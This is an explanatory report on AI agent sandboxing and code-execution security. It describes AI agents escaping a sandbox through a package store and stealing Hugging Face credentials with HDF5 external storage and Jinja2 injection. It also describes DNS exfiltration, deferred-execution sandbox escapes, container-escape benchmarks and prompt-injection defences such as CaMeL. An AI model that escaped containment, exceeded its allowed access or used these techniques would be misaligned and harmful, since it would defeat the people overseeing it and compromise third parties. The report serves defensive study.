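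### Reading files without running code

HDF5 is a file format for large arrays of numbers. An HDF5 file usually contains both the arrays and a description of them, but a feature called external storage lets it name another file that holds an array's bytes. A laboratory can then describe a huge recording without copying it. When a program reads the array, the HDF5 library opens the other file and returns its bytes.

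Hugging Face displays the first rows of datasets that people upload. To prepare them, programs called workers open the uploaded files. On 11 July an agent turned this service into a way to read the worker's own files:

1. The agent uploaded a valid HDF5 file whose external storage pointed to `/proc/self/environ`. On Linux, a process that reads this path gets its own environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access tokens.
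2. The agent asked the service for the dataset's first rows.
3. A worker opened the HDF5 file, and the library followed the reference to the worker's variables.
4. The service returned their contents to the agent as rows of data.

An array can carry a secret because computers store text as numbers. The word "key", for example, is 107, 101, 121.

The worker ran no code supplied by the agent, but it gave the agent credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. It also gave the agent the worker's source code, according to a passage of the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

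Heber (2026), executive director of the HDF Group, which maintains the format, points out that external storage behaved as documented. Hugging Face's service was vulnerable because it opened strangers' files with a library that could follow references to anything the worker was allowed to read. In LangSec's terms, the service needed to accept only self-contained files, but the library accepted many more. A format can create this gap even if it has no functions, loops or arithmetic.

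Heber recommends that services reject external storage in untrusted files unless they need it, and that they run the reading program with as few file permissions as possible. He gives the same warning about links to other files and plugins that the library loads at run time. A service that inspects files should report such references without opening them. The HDF Group also sees a need for a setting that would deny untrusted files access to outside resources by default.

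### Running Python through a template

The template gave the agents more than the HDF5 file had. OpenAI reports that an agent put a Jinja2 expression in an fsspec descriptor, and that a worker evaluated it outside any sandbox. The expression could start operating-system commands. The timed events from that day, in UTC, were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:12 | An agent prepares the HDF5 file. |
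| 04:38 | A worker opens it and returns its environment variables. |
| 05:04 | An agent posts Hugging Face's credentials on the message board. |
| 15:31 | An agent prepares the descriptor with the Jinja2 expression. |
| 16:07 | A worker runs an operating-system command from the expression. |

The agents had production credentials about eleven hours before they ran a command on a worker. They may have used the worker's source code to find the template flaw, though fsspec's code is public and could have been enough.

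Callahan (2026), in *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem*, adds that the expression was in the offset field, where the agent first tried 7 times 7 and got 49. This detail may be unreliable, because the news site Forkast presents Callahan as one of its "minds", which suggests that the article was machine-written. If it is right, the loader could have blocked the attack simply by requiring the offset to consist of digits before rendering anything. Checking the type after rendering is too late, because the code has already run by then, as it had in vLLM's argument parser.

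A loader that needs formulas could evaluate them with something like the three-rule calculator, and other loaders can leave templates switched off. According to its release notes, fsspec 2026.6.0 no longer parses templates in these descriptors by default. The version number suggests a June release, a month before the intrusion, but it isn't known which version Hugging Face's workers were running.

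### Why an address check stopped neither route

Hugging Face's loader used an allowlist to check the web addresses from which a dataset tried to load data. According to Elastic, a security software company, the agents first tried to make a worker request credentials from its cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that provides a server with information about itself. The allowlist blocked those requests.

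The HDF5 route avoided the check because the reference to the worker's files was inside an uploaded file that Hugging Face itself hosted. Fetching that file was legitimate. The HDF5 library then opened a local path, so there was no web address to check against the allowlist.

Template injection doesn't need a web address either. The worker evaluates the expression in its own memory before it uses the descriptor to fetch anything. The expression can then open network connections with Python's own functions, bypassing the allowlist in the loader.

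An allowlist in one function protects only the requests that pass through that function. The operating system could have denied the worker access to files it didn't need, whichever library tried to open them. But file permissions don't protect environment variables well, because a process can normally read its own, so a worker that opens untrusted files is safer if it never receives production credentials.

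### Two descriptions of the first route

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions two routes for running code, a "remote-code dataset loader" and template injection in a dataset configuration. In the company's timeline of 27 July, the first route instead only reads files. Both routes use the same loader.

The later description is better supported. OpenAI, which had records from the attacking side, states that the agent ran no operating-system commands at that stage, and Heber agrees that HDF5 ran none of the agent's code. These accounts are not fully independent, because Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, and Heber lists both companies' statements as his primary sources. But the later description is also consistent with the mechanism, because external storage can return a file without executing code.

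The first disclosure appeared three days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, while the company was still assessing the damage. "Remote-code dataset loader" was probably an early misdiagnosis. An administrator of a similar service who relied on that description might disable custom dataset code and fix the template but still leave the HDF5 route open.

### The escape, the spread and the repairs

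OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that fetched files for them. They exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make it relay other requests to the internet. They then took over a code-testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. From the first worker at Hugging Face, they went on to run code on 41 workers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the timeline quoted by Schneier, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to be connected with cybersecurity tests.

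Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. They took 7,677 of these on 11 July, according to the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems, according to a correction by the company that Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

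Hugging Face closed both routes through the loader. Heber explains that the company changed how its own software handles HDF5's external references, so the repair did not involve updating the HDF5 library. The company also rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. According to noze, Hugging Face also blocked the workers' access to the cloud metadata service. The changes outside the loader would limit the damage if an intruder found another way in.

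### Other interpreters in the same incident

The data loader was not the only place where the agents found a second language. OpenAI describes three more:

- **Groovy in the package store.** Artifactory accepts plugins written in Groovy, the scripting language that also caused trouble in Elasticsearch. In late June, before the attack on Hugging Face, agents obtained administrator rights in Artifactory and installed plugins that ran commands on its server.
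- **Ruby objects in a package.** On 13 July, agents had Artifactory store a Ruby package and then sent a request that made it rebuild objects from the package's data. This deserialisation ran the agents' code before Artifactory had checked that the action was safe.
- **JavaScript in a screenshot service.** An agent gave a public screenshot service a very long web address that contained an entire page. The service's browser ran the script in the page, which requested data from other sites and displayed the answers. The agent then read the answers from the picture.

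The operator of the screenshot service presumably meant to offer pictures of web pages, but the service's browser also ran strangers' programs, and the screenshots showed them the results. Similarly, OpenAI had included its package store as a controlled way to install software, but it became the agents' main route to the internet.

### Code that arrives with a model

People who download a model may also receive templates and settings that their software will interpret. Many chat models come with a chat template, which turns a conversation into the single text that the model expects, with markers showing who wrote each message. These templates are often written in Jinja2 because conversations vary in length, so the template needs a loop.

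CVE-2024-34359, an early example of the risk, was a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running models on one's own computer. The package read the chat template from the model file and rendered it in Jinja2's standard, unsandboxed environment. A hostile template could therefore run Python on the computer of anyone who downloaded the model and started a conversation with it. The attack did not depend on the model's output, because the package renders the template to prepare the model's input. The developers fixed the flaw in 2024 by switching to sandboxed rendering.

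A configuration file can also lead to code execution without containing any code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, reads each model's `config.json` file. Tenable's *CVE-2026-4372* describes a flaw in an internal field that selects the implementation of attention, a central calculation in language models. An attacker could set this field to the name of a Hugging Face repository. When someone loaded the model in the standard way, Transformers downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it with that person's full permissions.

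When the `trust_remote_code` setting in Transformers is off, the library should not run code that comes with a model. But OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) reports that the flaw bypassed this setting and gave the victim no sign of it. VPNCentral's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs* traces the download to a feature for fetching kernels, which are optimised routines for heavy calculations. The setting did not cover that feature, just as Hugging Face's address check did not cover local files.

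The dangerous value was a plain name, so checking for template syntax would not have helped. The software fetched and ran whatever was stored under that name. A field like this should accept only approved implementations, or the library should at least require the same consent as it does before running other outside code.

OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 7.8 out of 10, which counts as high, although the published record describes it as critical. The score is lower partly because an attacker can't connect directly to a victim's computer and has to get someone there to load the model. This is a modest obstacle, since the library's main purpose is loading models that other people have published. The record, which MITRE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) dates to 24 May 2026, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected and advises users to upgrade.

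### What sandboxed rendering does

Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode for untrusted templates. The engine checks attribute lookups and function calls as the template runs, and stops the template if one could give it access to the rest of Python. This also catches forbidden names that the template assembles while running, which a filter on the source text would miss. Variable substitution, loops and arithmetic still work, so most legitimate templates need no changes.

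SecureLayer7's *mcp-contextforge-gateway Server-Side Template Injection (SSTI) leading to RCE* describes a repair of this kind in ContextForge, a gateway between AI systems and their tools. The developers switched to the sandboxed mode and added a scan that rejects suspicious templates before the gateway stores them. They also had to stop the gateway from passing templates the sandbox blocked to a second, less restricted way of rendering text.

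Jinja2's sandboxed mode has also had vulnerabilities. Python strings have a `format` method, which fills in blanks using a small language that can read the attributes of objects. The sandbox therefore has to restrict that language as well as the template language. CIRCL (2025) reproduces an advisory for CVE-2025-27516, a flaw that let a template use one of Jinja2's filters to reach the unrestricted version of `format` and then run Python. Version 3.1.6 fixed it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1475* (2026) records another escape through an indirect reference to the same method.

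A flaw in the engine can also let an attacker bypass the sandbox. Jinja2 translates each template into Python before running it, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1472* (2026) describes an error in that translation. An attacker who controlled both a template's contents and its file name could run code even with the sandbox on. The attack is harder because it requires control of the file name, but some services let users upload and name templates.

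Even if Jinja2 has no bugs, a sandboxed template can use whatever the surrounding program gives it. If the program passes it an object with a permitted method for writing files, the template can write files. Copier, a tool that creates new software projects from templates, was meant to restrict templates to certain folders. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1271* (2026), templates that Copier classed as safe could read and write files anywhere Copier's user could.

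The sandboxed mode doesn't limit running time either. A template of a few lines can repeat an operation ten billion times by nesting two loops of 100,000 steps each.

At Hugging Face, sandboxed rendering would probably have stopped the Jinja2 expression if the workers had an up-to-date version. It would not have affected the HDF5 file, which the agents had already used to obtain production credentials that morning.

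## Sandboxed code interpreters and how their isolation has failed

Jinja2's sandboxed mode can refuse dangerous operations because most templates need very few of Python's features. A code interpreter tool has to allow far more, so its safety depends on what the running code can access.

Anyone who uploads a spreadsheet to ChatGPT and asks for statistics is using a code interpreter. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) gives this example and points out that an attacker can get hostile code into an interpreter without prompt injection, by compromising a library it loads. Amazon's interpreter comes with more than 270 third-party packages.

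### The layers around the code

The Python program runs as a process. The operating system keeps it out of other processes' memory, but the program normally has all the rights of the account that started it.

A container gives a group of processes their own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program that escapes a container inside a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from the physical machine. A microVM is a lightweight virtual machine.

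| Layer | What it restricts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Access to other programs' memory | The code has every right of the account that started it |
| Container | Which files, processes and connections the code can see | A kernel flaw or a careless setting lets the code out |
| Virtual machine | Access to the real machine | The hypervisor has a flaw |
| File system | Which files the code can read and write | Another program later runs a file that the code wrote |
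| Network | Where the code can send data | A permitted service passes the data on |
| Credentials | What the code can do on other systems | The code misuses a permission it holds, without leaving the sandbox |

Vercel, a cloud development company, combines all of these. Its Vercel Sandbox runs each customer's code in a Linux container inside a separate microVM. The company assumes the code is hostile and already controls the microVM's kernel, so it treats the microVM as the security boundary and the container as an extra.

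Vercel's firewall runs on the host machine, where code in the sandbox can't switch it off. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it first sends the name of the server it is trying to reach. The firewall checks this name against the customer's allowlist and, according to Vercel, rejects a forbidden destination before any data leaves. The customer has to turn this on, because sandboxes have unrestricted internet access by default. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* suggests changing the rules during a job, so that a program could install its packages first and then lose network access before it runs untrusted code.

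The firewall can also add credentials to outgoing requests. For example, the code requests a file from a service without giving a password, and the firewall adds the password before forwarding the request. The code can use the service but can't read the password. It can still do any damage the password allows, such as deleting the file.

Many agents have fewer layers than this. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that much open-source agent software relies on ordinary Docker containers.

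### A missing container in CrewAI

CrewAI is a framework in which several agents work together on a task. Its Code Interpreter Tool was supposed to run Python in a Docker container. If the tool couldn't reach Docker, it ran the code in a restricted Python environment called SandboxPython instead.

SandboxPython had a denylist of modules. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) explains that the list left out `ctypes`, a standard module that lets Python call C functions. Code that can call C functions can bypass restrictions that exist only in Python. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026) rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity. The flaw affected developers who had added the tool to an agent or switched on the agent's code execution setting.

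The agent's answers would not reveal the change. If a developer tests an agent on a laptop with Docker and then installs it on a server without Docker, the agent calculates the same averages on both machines, but on the server its code runs without a container. A separate entry in the same note, CVE-2026-2287, covers the case where Docker stops while the agent is in use.

CrewAI replied that the tool checked for Docker before each execution and that its documentation described the fallback. Even if both points are true, switching to a weaker sandbox doesn't protect users who were relying on Docker, and the company conceded that users might expect Docker isolation throughout. The tool could instead fail closed, refusing to run code when the container is missing. The interpreter would then stop working whenever Docker did, which the fallback was presumably meant to prevent.

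The company first planned to add `ctypes` and related modules to the denylist and to consider an option to fail closed. By 20 May 2026 it had removed the whole tool, including the Docker version, and was directing users to external sandboxes such as E2B and Daytona. It says current releases fix all four flaws in the note, including the other two, which let an attacker read files on the server and send requests to internal services.

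Sandboxes built inside a language have failed elsewhere too. vm2 is a library for running untrusted JavaScript. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* describes a vm2 flaw with the maximum severity of 10. A developer who copied an example configuration from vm2's instructions gave sandboxed code a way to load modules outside the sandbox. The maintainer fixed the reported attack in version 3.11.7, but some broad settings remain risky. Because vm2 has had many such escapes, GitLab recommends containers or separate processes for untrusted code.

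### Name lookups in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter runs code in microVMs, which BeyondTrust praised. This gave it strong process isolation, but there was a gap in the network layer.

The service offers three network modes. Public mode has no restrictions, and VPC mode puts the interpreter in a private network that the customer controls. Amazon originally advertised the third, sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust found that code in sandbox mode could still look up domain names on the public internet.

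A domain name system (DNS) lookup can carry information. To find the numerical address for a name, a computer asks a DNS server, which passes the question on until it reaches the server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner can run that server and see the names looked up in that domain. If a program looks up `ada.example.org`, the owner of `example.org` can learn the word "ada" even though the program never connects to the site. The owner also chooses the numbers in the answer, which can carry information back to the program. BeyondTrust used this channel to send commands to code in the interpreter and receive the results.

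How much an attacker could steal depended on the credentials layer. The interpreter gets its access to other Amazon services from a role, a set of permissions that the customer assigns. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, the role could read stored files, and the researchers copied out invented customer records and keys. The default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read every storage bucket in the customer's account and every password in Amazon's service for storing secrets. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also studied the DNS channel and reported that weak default permissions could let an attacker compromise other AgentCore agents in the same account.

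BeyondTrust told Amazon about the channel on 1 September 2025. Amazon reproduced the problem and released a fix on 1 November, but had withdrawn it by 17 November. On 23 December, Amazon told the researchers that it would change the documentation instead. A week later, it rated the severity 7.5 out of 10 and awarded the researcher a $100 gift card.

In its public statement, Amazon described the service as "operating as expected". It said that sandbox mode is meant to give access only to S3, Amazon's storage service, and that name lookups are on so that S3 works. It recommended VPC mode for customers who want complete isolation. A program does normally need a lookup to find S3, but Amazon did not explain why the program could also look up names unrelated to S3. Vercel's strictest network mode blocks name lookups as well as connections.

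Amazon closed the channel in mid-April 2026, about a month after BeyondTrust made it public. Reports from March, such as The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026), are out of date where they give Amazon's earlier position that the channel was intended functionality.

### Leaks through approved destinations

A firewall can check the first server that a program contacts, but not what that server does next. In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security start-up AIR had found a flaw of this kind in Vercel Sandbox. The flaw involves digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity to one another. In AIR's demonstration, code in the sandbox sent a specially made certificate to an approved server. The certificate triggered a request to a server controlled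 by the attacker, and that request carried the data out. The firewall didn't block the request because the sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly.

According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time because it was not yet clear how to repair the flaw. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited it but could not rule that out. These details come from AIR alone, and Vercel had not commented when Smalley's article appeared. In July, OpenAI's agents had also left their sandbox through an approved service, which GitLab (2026) describes as the only one on the allowlist.

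Keeping credentials outside the sandbox has a similar weakness. Docker Sandboxes, a product for coding agents, runs each agent in a microVM and leaves the credentials with a proxy on the host, much as Vercel does. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a flaw in how the proxy restricted credentials to destinations the developer had approved. A change to a third-party agent kit (a package that configures an agent) could make the proxy send them to a new destination without new approval from the developer, so an attacker could have obtained them without breaking out of the microVM. The flaw affected connections to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026.

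### Files that run later

A sandbox on a developer's computer usually lets a coding agent write anywhere in the project folder, since editing the project is the agent's job. Some other programs run files they find in that folder. In deferred execution, the agent writes code to an ordinary file and another program runs it later, often outside the sandbox.

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, published seven findings of sandbox failures in coding tools, several of which worked this way. They work for the company Pillar Security, and the series appeared in July. One finding concerns Cursor. Many Python projects keep their own Python interpreter in the project folder, in what programmers call a virtual environment. The failure took four steps:

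1. The agent changed the interpreter file. The sandbox allowed this because the file was in the project folder.
2. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, searched the project for interpreters.
3. The extension started the changed file as part of the search.
4. The agent's code ran outside the sandbox.

The sandbox correctly enforced its rules on the agent's process, but the code ultimately ran in the extension's process, which those rules did not cover.

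The table lists all seven findings. Gemini CLI, like Antigravity, is a coding tool from Google.

| Product | What the agent could do | What the sandbox missed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Change a project's Python interpreter | The Python extension ran it | Fixed |
| Cursor | Keep Git settings in a folder not named `.git` | The Git extension ran a helper program named in the settings | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
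| Cursor | Write hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments | Cursor ran them without a sandbox | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | Write a task file for the editor | The editor ran the task on its own | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | Use macOS features missing from the sandbox's denylist | Some of them could start programs outside it | Google lowered the severity |
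| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Send requests to Docker on the same computer | Docker has privileges that the agent lacks | Fixed |
| Codex | Run `git show`, approved by name | Some of its options have side effects | Fixed in 0.95.0 |

The first four rows are examples of deferred execution. The `git show` finding is argument injection, like the flaws that Trail of Bits found. The Docker finding doesn't require a file, because Docker already runs with broad access on many developers' computers. An agent that can send commands to Docker can use it to do things that the sandbox forbids.

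In the Git finding, Cursor's path rule for protecting Git's settings failed because it looked for the usual folder name, but Git can keep its settings in a folder with another name. Claude Code's option filters had failed because of the same kind of mismatch.

OpenAI rated the Codex flaw high severity and paid a bounty for it. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but considered the flaws difficult to exploit, because an attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a repository with hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says Google "downgraded its two and moved on". Google is right about the precondition, but developers often open other people's repositories. Letting an agent edit a repository's files also doesn't mean agreeing to let it run commands outside the sandbox.

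Pillar sells software that monitors how agents' files reach other programs, so it has an interest in presenting these handoffs as the main danger. But Cursor and OpenAI issued fixes and Google accepted the reports, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

A stronger virtual machine would not prevent deferred execution if the agent's folder were still shared with the host. Cohen and colleagues prefer running the helper programs under the agent's restrictions where possible, and requiring approval before an agent changes a file that can trigger execution. A hosted interpreter that deletes its files after each session leaves other programs fewer files to run, but the problem returns if a user downloads a generated script and runs it.

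### Whether models will write harmful code

A model may refuse to write harmful code, and if it doesn't, a sandbox may still contain the code. These protections are separate, so testing one gives little information about the other.

*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested whether models would comply with requests for programs that use a lot of processor time, memory or disk space. Chua sent 1,260 prompts to seven models from OpenAI and Google, each with its provider's own code interpreter. Sixty prompts were direct requests, and the other 1,200 combined 60 tasks with 20 cover stories, such as a claim that the user was adjusting a test system. Another model, GPT-4.1, then sorted the results. The table shows the main outcomes in percent.

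| Model | Refused | Completed the task | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6 | 16.4 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0 | 20.3 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8 | 19.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0 | 40.5 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6 | 38.2 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5 | 43.7 | 17.0 |
| o4-mini | 7.1 | 70.2 | 12.2 |

In the remaining cases, the model suggested something safer, asked a question or wrote code that didn't do the job.

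The tasks were mild, though Chua treats the low refusal rates as a serious weakness. One was to create a million small data objects and report how much memory they used, which a programmer might reasonably request. He also kept the prompts within the usual limits of such interpreters, including a memory cap of one or two gigabytes, so a completed task did not mean that anything had broken.

The timeouts are hard to interpret as well. Google documents a 30-second limit for its interpreter, while Chua found no documented limit for OpenAI's. Gemini's high figures may therefore partly reflect Google stopping programs early, as a sandbox should. Chua's time limit is also unclear, because the paper gives it as five minutes in one place and three in another.

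*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) examined more serious acts, such as reading sensitive files, in 57,000 tests on two open-source interpreters with six models. The researchers checked the state of the machine afterwards, because a model can refuse in its reply while its code still runs. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct access to a terminal. OpenCodeInterpreter scans code for forbidden syntax, then runs it in a sandbox.

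They also ran one model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on both interpreters. Each row gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, for requests in ordinary language.

| Where the attack was | OpenInterpreter | OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| In a false history of the conversation | 87.1 | 66.9 |
| In the user's message | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| In the output of a tool | 69.6 | 72.4 |
| In the system prompt, behind a trigger word | 28.5 | 38.0 |
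| All four together | 63.2 | 60.0 |

The more restrictive design lowered the success rate by only about 3 points across all four attacks, although Ba and colleagues emphasise the 20-point improvement in the first row. The overall drop was small partly because the researchers used different versions of the tool-output attack on the two interpreters. On OpenCodeInterpreter, they put the hostile code straight into the execution step, so the model had no chance to refuse it.

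GPT-5-mini had the lowest overall rate, 48.0 percent, even though it ran on OpenInterpreter, which has no built-in filter. The model refused 22.5 percent of the requests. GPT-4o was more capable than GPT-3.5-Turbo but did worse on the same interpreter, at 69.3 percent. These are old models, and the percentages may not apply to current ones.

The wording of an attack also affected its success rate. Across the tests, step-by-step descriptions of a harmful program succeeded 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent for ordinary requests and 48.4 percent for finished code. A filter that searches the user's message for dangerous code would miss the step-by-step descriptions, which succeeded most often.

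The researchers ran both interpreters inside their own Docker containers, and attacks could succeed by changing files or processes there, so none of these percentages measures how often code escaped a container.

### Whether models can break out

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models can escape from a container. In their test, SandboxEscapeBench, a model gets a command line inside the container and instructions to get out. The container runs inside a virtual machine, and the model succeeds if it reads a file on the virtual machine but outside the container. If the model escapes, the virtual machine still separates it from the physical computer.

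The test has 18 scenarios, each with a known weakness that the researchers planted. Eight involve the software and settings used to run a container, six involve the kernel, and four involve Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers. An expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5. The weaknesses rated 1 or 2, such as a container with too many privileges, would take a security professional less than half an hour to exploit.

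In the original experiment, each model had five attempts at each scenario and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 50 percent of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 percent. Both did well on the easy scenarios and scored 40 percent at level 3, but no model solved a scenario at level 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

GPT-5.2 scored 27 percent. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Some of the drop may also come from unwillingness to try. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 scenarios at the outset, and in 92 percent of its failures it stopped before using up its tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early. When a model gives up, its low score is therefore poor evidence that it couldn't escape a container.

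These results went out of date within months. In a later round with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 times, about 16 percent of its attempts if it made all 90. Every failure involved a sandbox crash that left the model unable to continue. The larger token limit makes the comparison with earlier models uneven, but the test can no longer be used to tell whether newer models are better at escaping.

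The models also found four unintended ways out of the sandbox, which the researchers had built to test escapes. Two used default login credentials that the researchers had left in the virtual machine.

Every scenario in SandboxEscapeBench contains a weakness, so the benchmark doesn't measure how likely a model is to escape from a well-configured, up-to-date container. It also doesn't test escapes from the virtual machine. Vercel tested whether Kimi K3, an open-weight model, could escape a virtual machine. Vercel's *Everything hackable will get hacked* reports that the model failed to leave Vercel Sandbox, though it mapped the microVM's kernel for weak points and built its own virtual machine.

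Vercel then offered outside researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking its sandbox in a two-week challenge, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. In October 2026, independent researcher Paulos Yibelo found a way to escape from a virtual machine to the host, which Kimi K3 had failed to do. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports that the flaw is in KVM, the Linux virtualisation technology that Vercel and most of the cloud depend on, and that it could expose other customers' data on the same machine. Vercel confirmed the flaw and paid Yibelo $50,000.

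## Replacing a general language with a smaller one

A virtual machine runs any program and is meant to limit the damage. Developers can instead give the model a smaller language that can express the task but not most harmful programs. This also rules out some useful programs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes patterns that deliberately make this tradeoff by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

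### Literals and arithmetic

The arithmetic-only calculator described earlier doesn't need a parser of its own, because Python's standard library can turn an expression into a tree without running it. For `17 * 7 * 24`, the top of the tree is a multiplication, with 24 on its right and a smaller multiplication, 17 times 7, on its left. A short function can then work through the tree with three rules:

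1. If the part is a number, return it.
2. If the part is one of the four operations or a minus sign, calculate the values it applies to, then apply it.
3. If the part is anything else, reject the whole expression.

The third rule also covers any construct that a later version of Python adds. Python's `ast.literal_eval` follows the same principle but permits only literals. Both need a limit on the length of the input, because a very deeply nested expression can crash Python.

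Adding to the list of permitted parts can make the language unsafe. Suppose users ask for formulas like `order.total * 0.2`, and the developer adds a rule that looks up whatever name follows a dot. An attacker could then follow the links between values and classes, as with `eval`, so this one rule can undo the protection the other three provide. A safer version looks up names such as `order.total` and `order.tax` in its own table of permitted names and never uses Python's attribute lookup.

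### Grammars for shell commands

A parser rejects an invalid string after the model has written it, whereas constrained decoding applies the grammar while the model is writing. A model produces text one token at a time by scoring every possible next token, and constrained decoding removes the tokens that the grammar forbids at that point.

In May 2026, NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* tested this on commands for Bash, a widely used shell. Software built the grammars from the commands' help texts. In one task, a very small model had to delete the files named in a list. It had written `cat /workspace/files.txt |` and was about to start a new line, which would have broken the command. The grammar allowed only 37 tokens, and the most likely of them began the word `xargs`, which was correct.

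Across 13 small models and 299 tasks, the average success rate rose from 62.5 to 75.2 percent. The weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved from 16.7 to 59.2 percent, while some of the stronger ones gained only one or two percentage points. Tasks with loops or chains of commands did not improve.

These figures measure reliability, and NVIDIA warns that its grammars don't prove a command safe. The `xargs` command deletes files whether the request came from the user or a hostile web page. The published grammar for `grep` also accepts almost any string without spaces as a search term, including `--count`, so the argument injection problem remains. When a command failed a syntax check, the system let the model retry without the grammar. That makes sense in a reliability experiment, but an attacker could use it to bypass a security control.

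A grammar can be stricter than the command it describes. NVIDIA suggests rules that permit only HTTPS web addresses, require time limits or leave out destructive options. The host runtime should enforce these rules by checking the finished command against the grammar just before running it.

### How CaMeL handles a request

A command or formula covers only one step, but an assistant's task may need several, with untrusted text between them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, which gives the model a small language for writing the whole plan.

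Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through the main example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. A planning model sees this request, but never the notes, and writes a program along these lines:

```
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
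address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(address, document)
```

The function `ask_reader` calls a separate model that reads the notes but has no tools. Its answers go into variables, and the planning model never receives them. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. He also points out that the reading model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, so the company that supplies the planning model need not see the notes.

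CaMeL adds a purpose-built interpreter for a restricted version of Python. The interpreter uses Python's parser to turn the program into a tree, then carries out each part itself, as the calculator does. The restricted language excludes arbitrary `while` loops, for example (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*).

The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. Since `address` comes from the notes, it inherits their origin. Before each tool runs, a policy checks its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_email` might require that every recipient already has permission to read the document.

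Suppose an outsider can edit the meeting notes:

| What the outsider puts in the notes | What happens |
|---|---|
| An instruction to delete the user's calendar | The reading model may try to obey, but it has no tools, and the program has no step that deletes anything |
| The outsider's address in place of Bob's | The policy blocks the email or asks the user |
| The title of another document that Bob may read | Bob receives the wrong document |

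The second change would have worked under Willison's original design, because the program's steps are correct and only the address is wrong. The policy blocks the wrong address but can't block the wrong title, since Bob is allowed to read that document.

The policy can also block the genuine request. If nobody has recorded Bob as a permitted reader, the policy treats his real address the same way as the outsider's, and the assistant has to ask the user. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that somebody must write and maintain the policies, and that users may tire of the questions. Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts suggests that this fatigue can be a serious problem.

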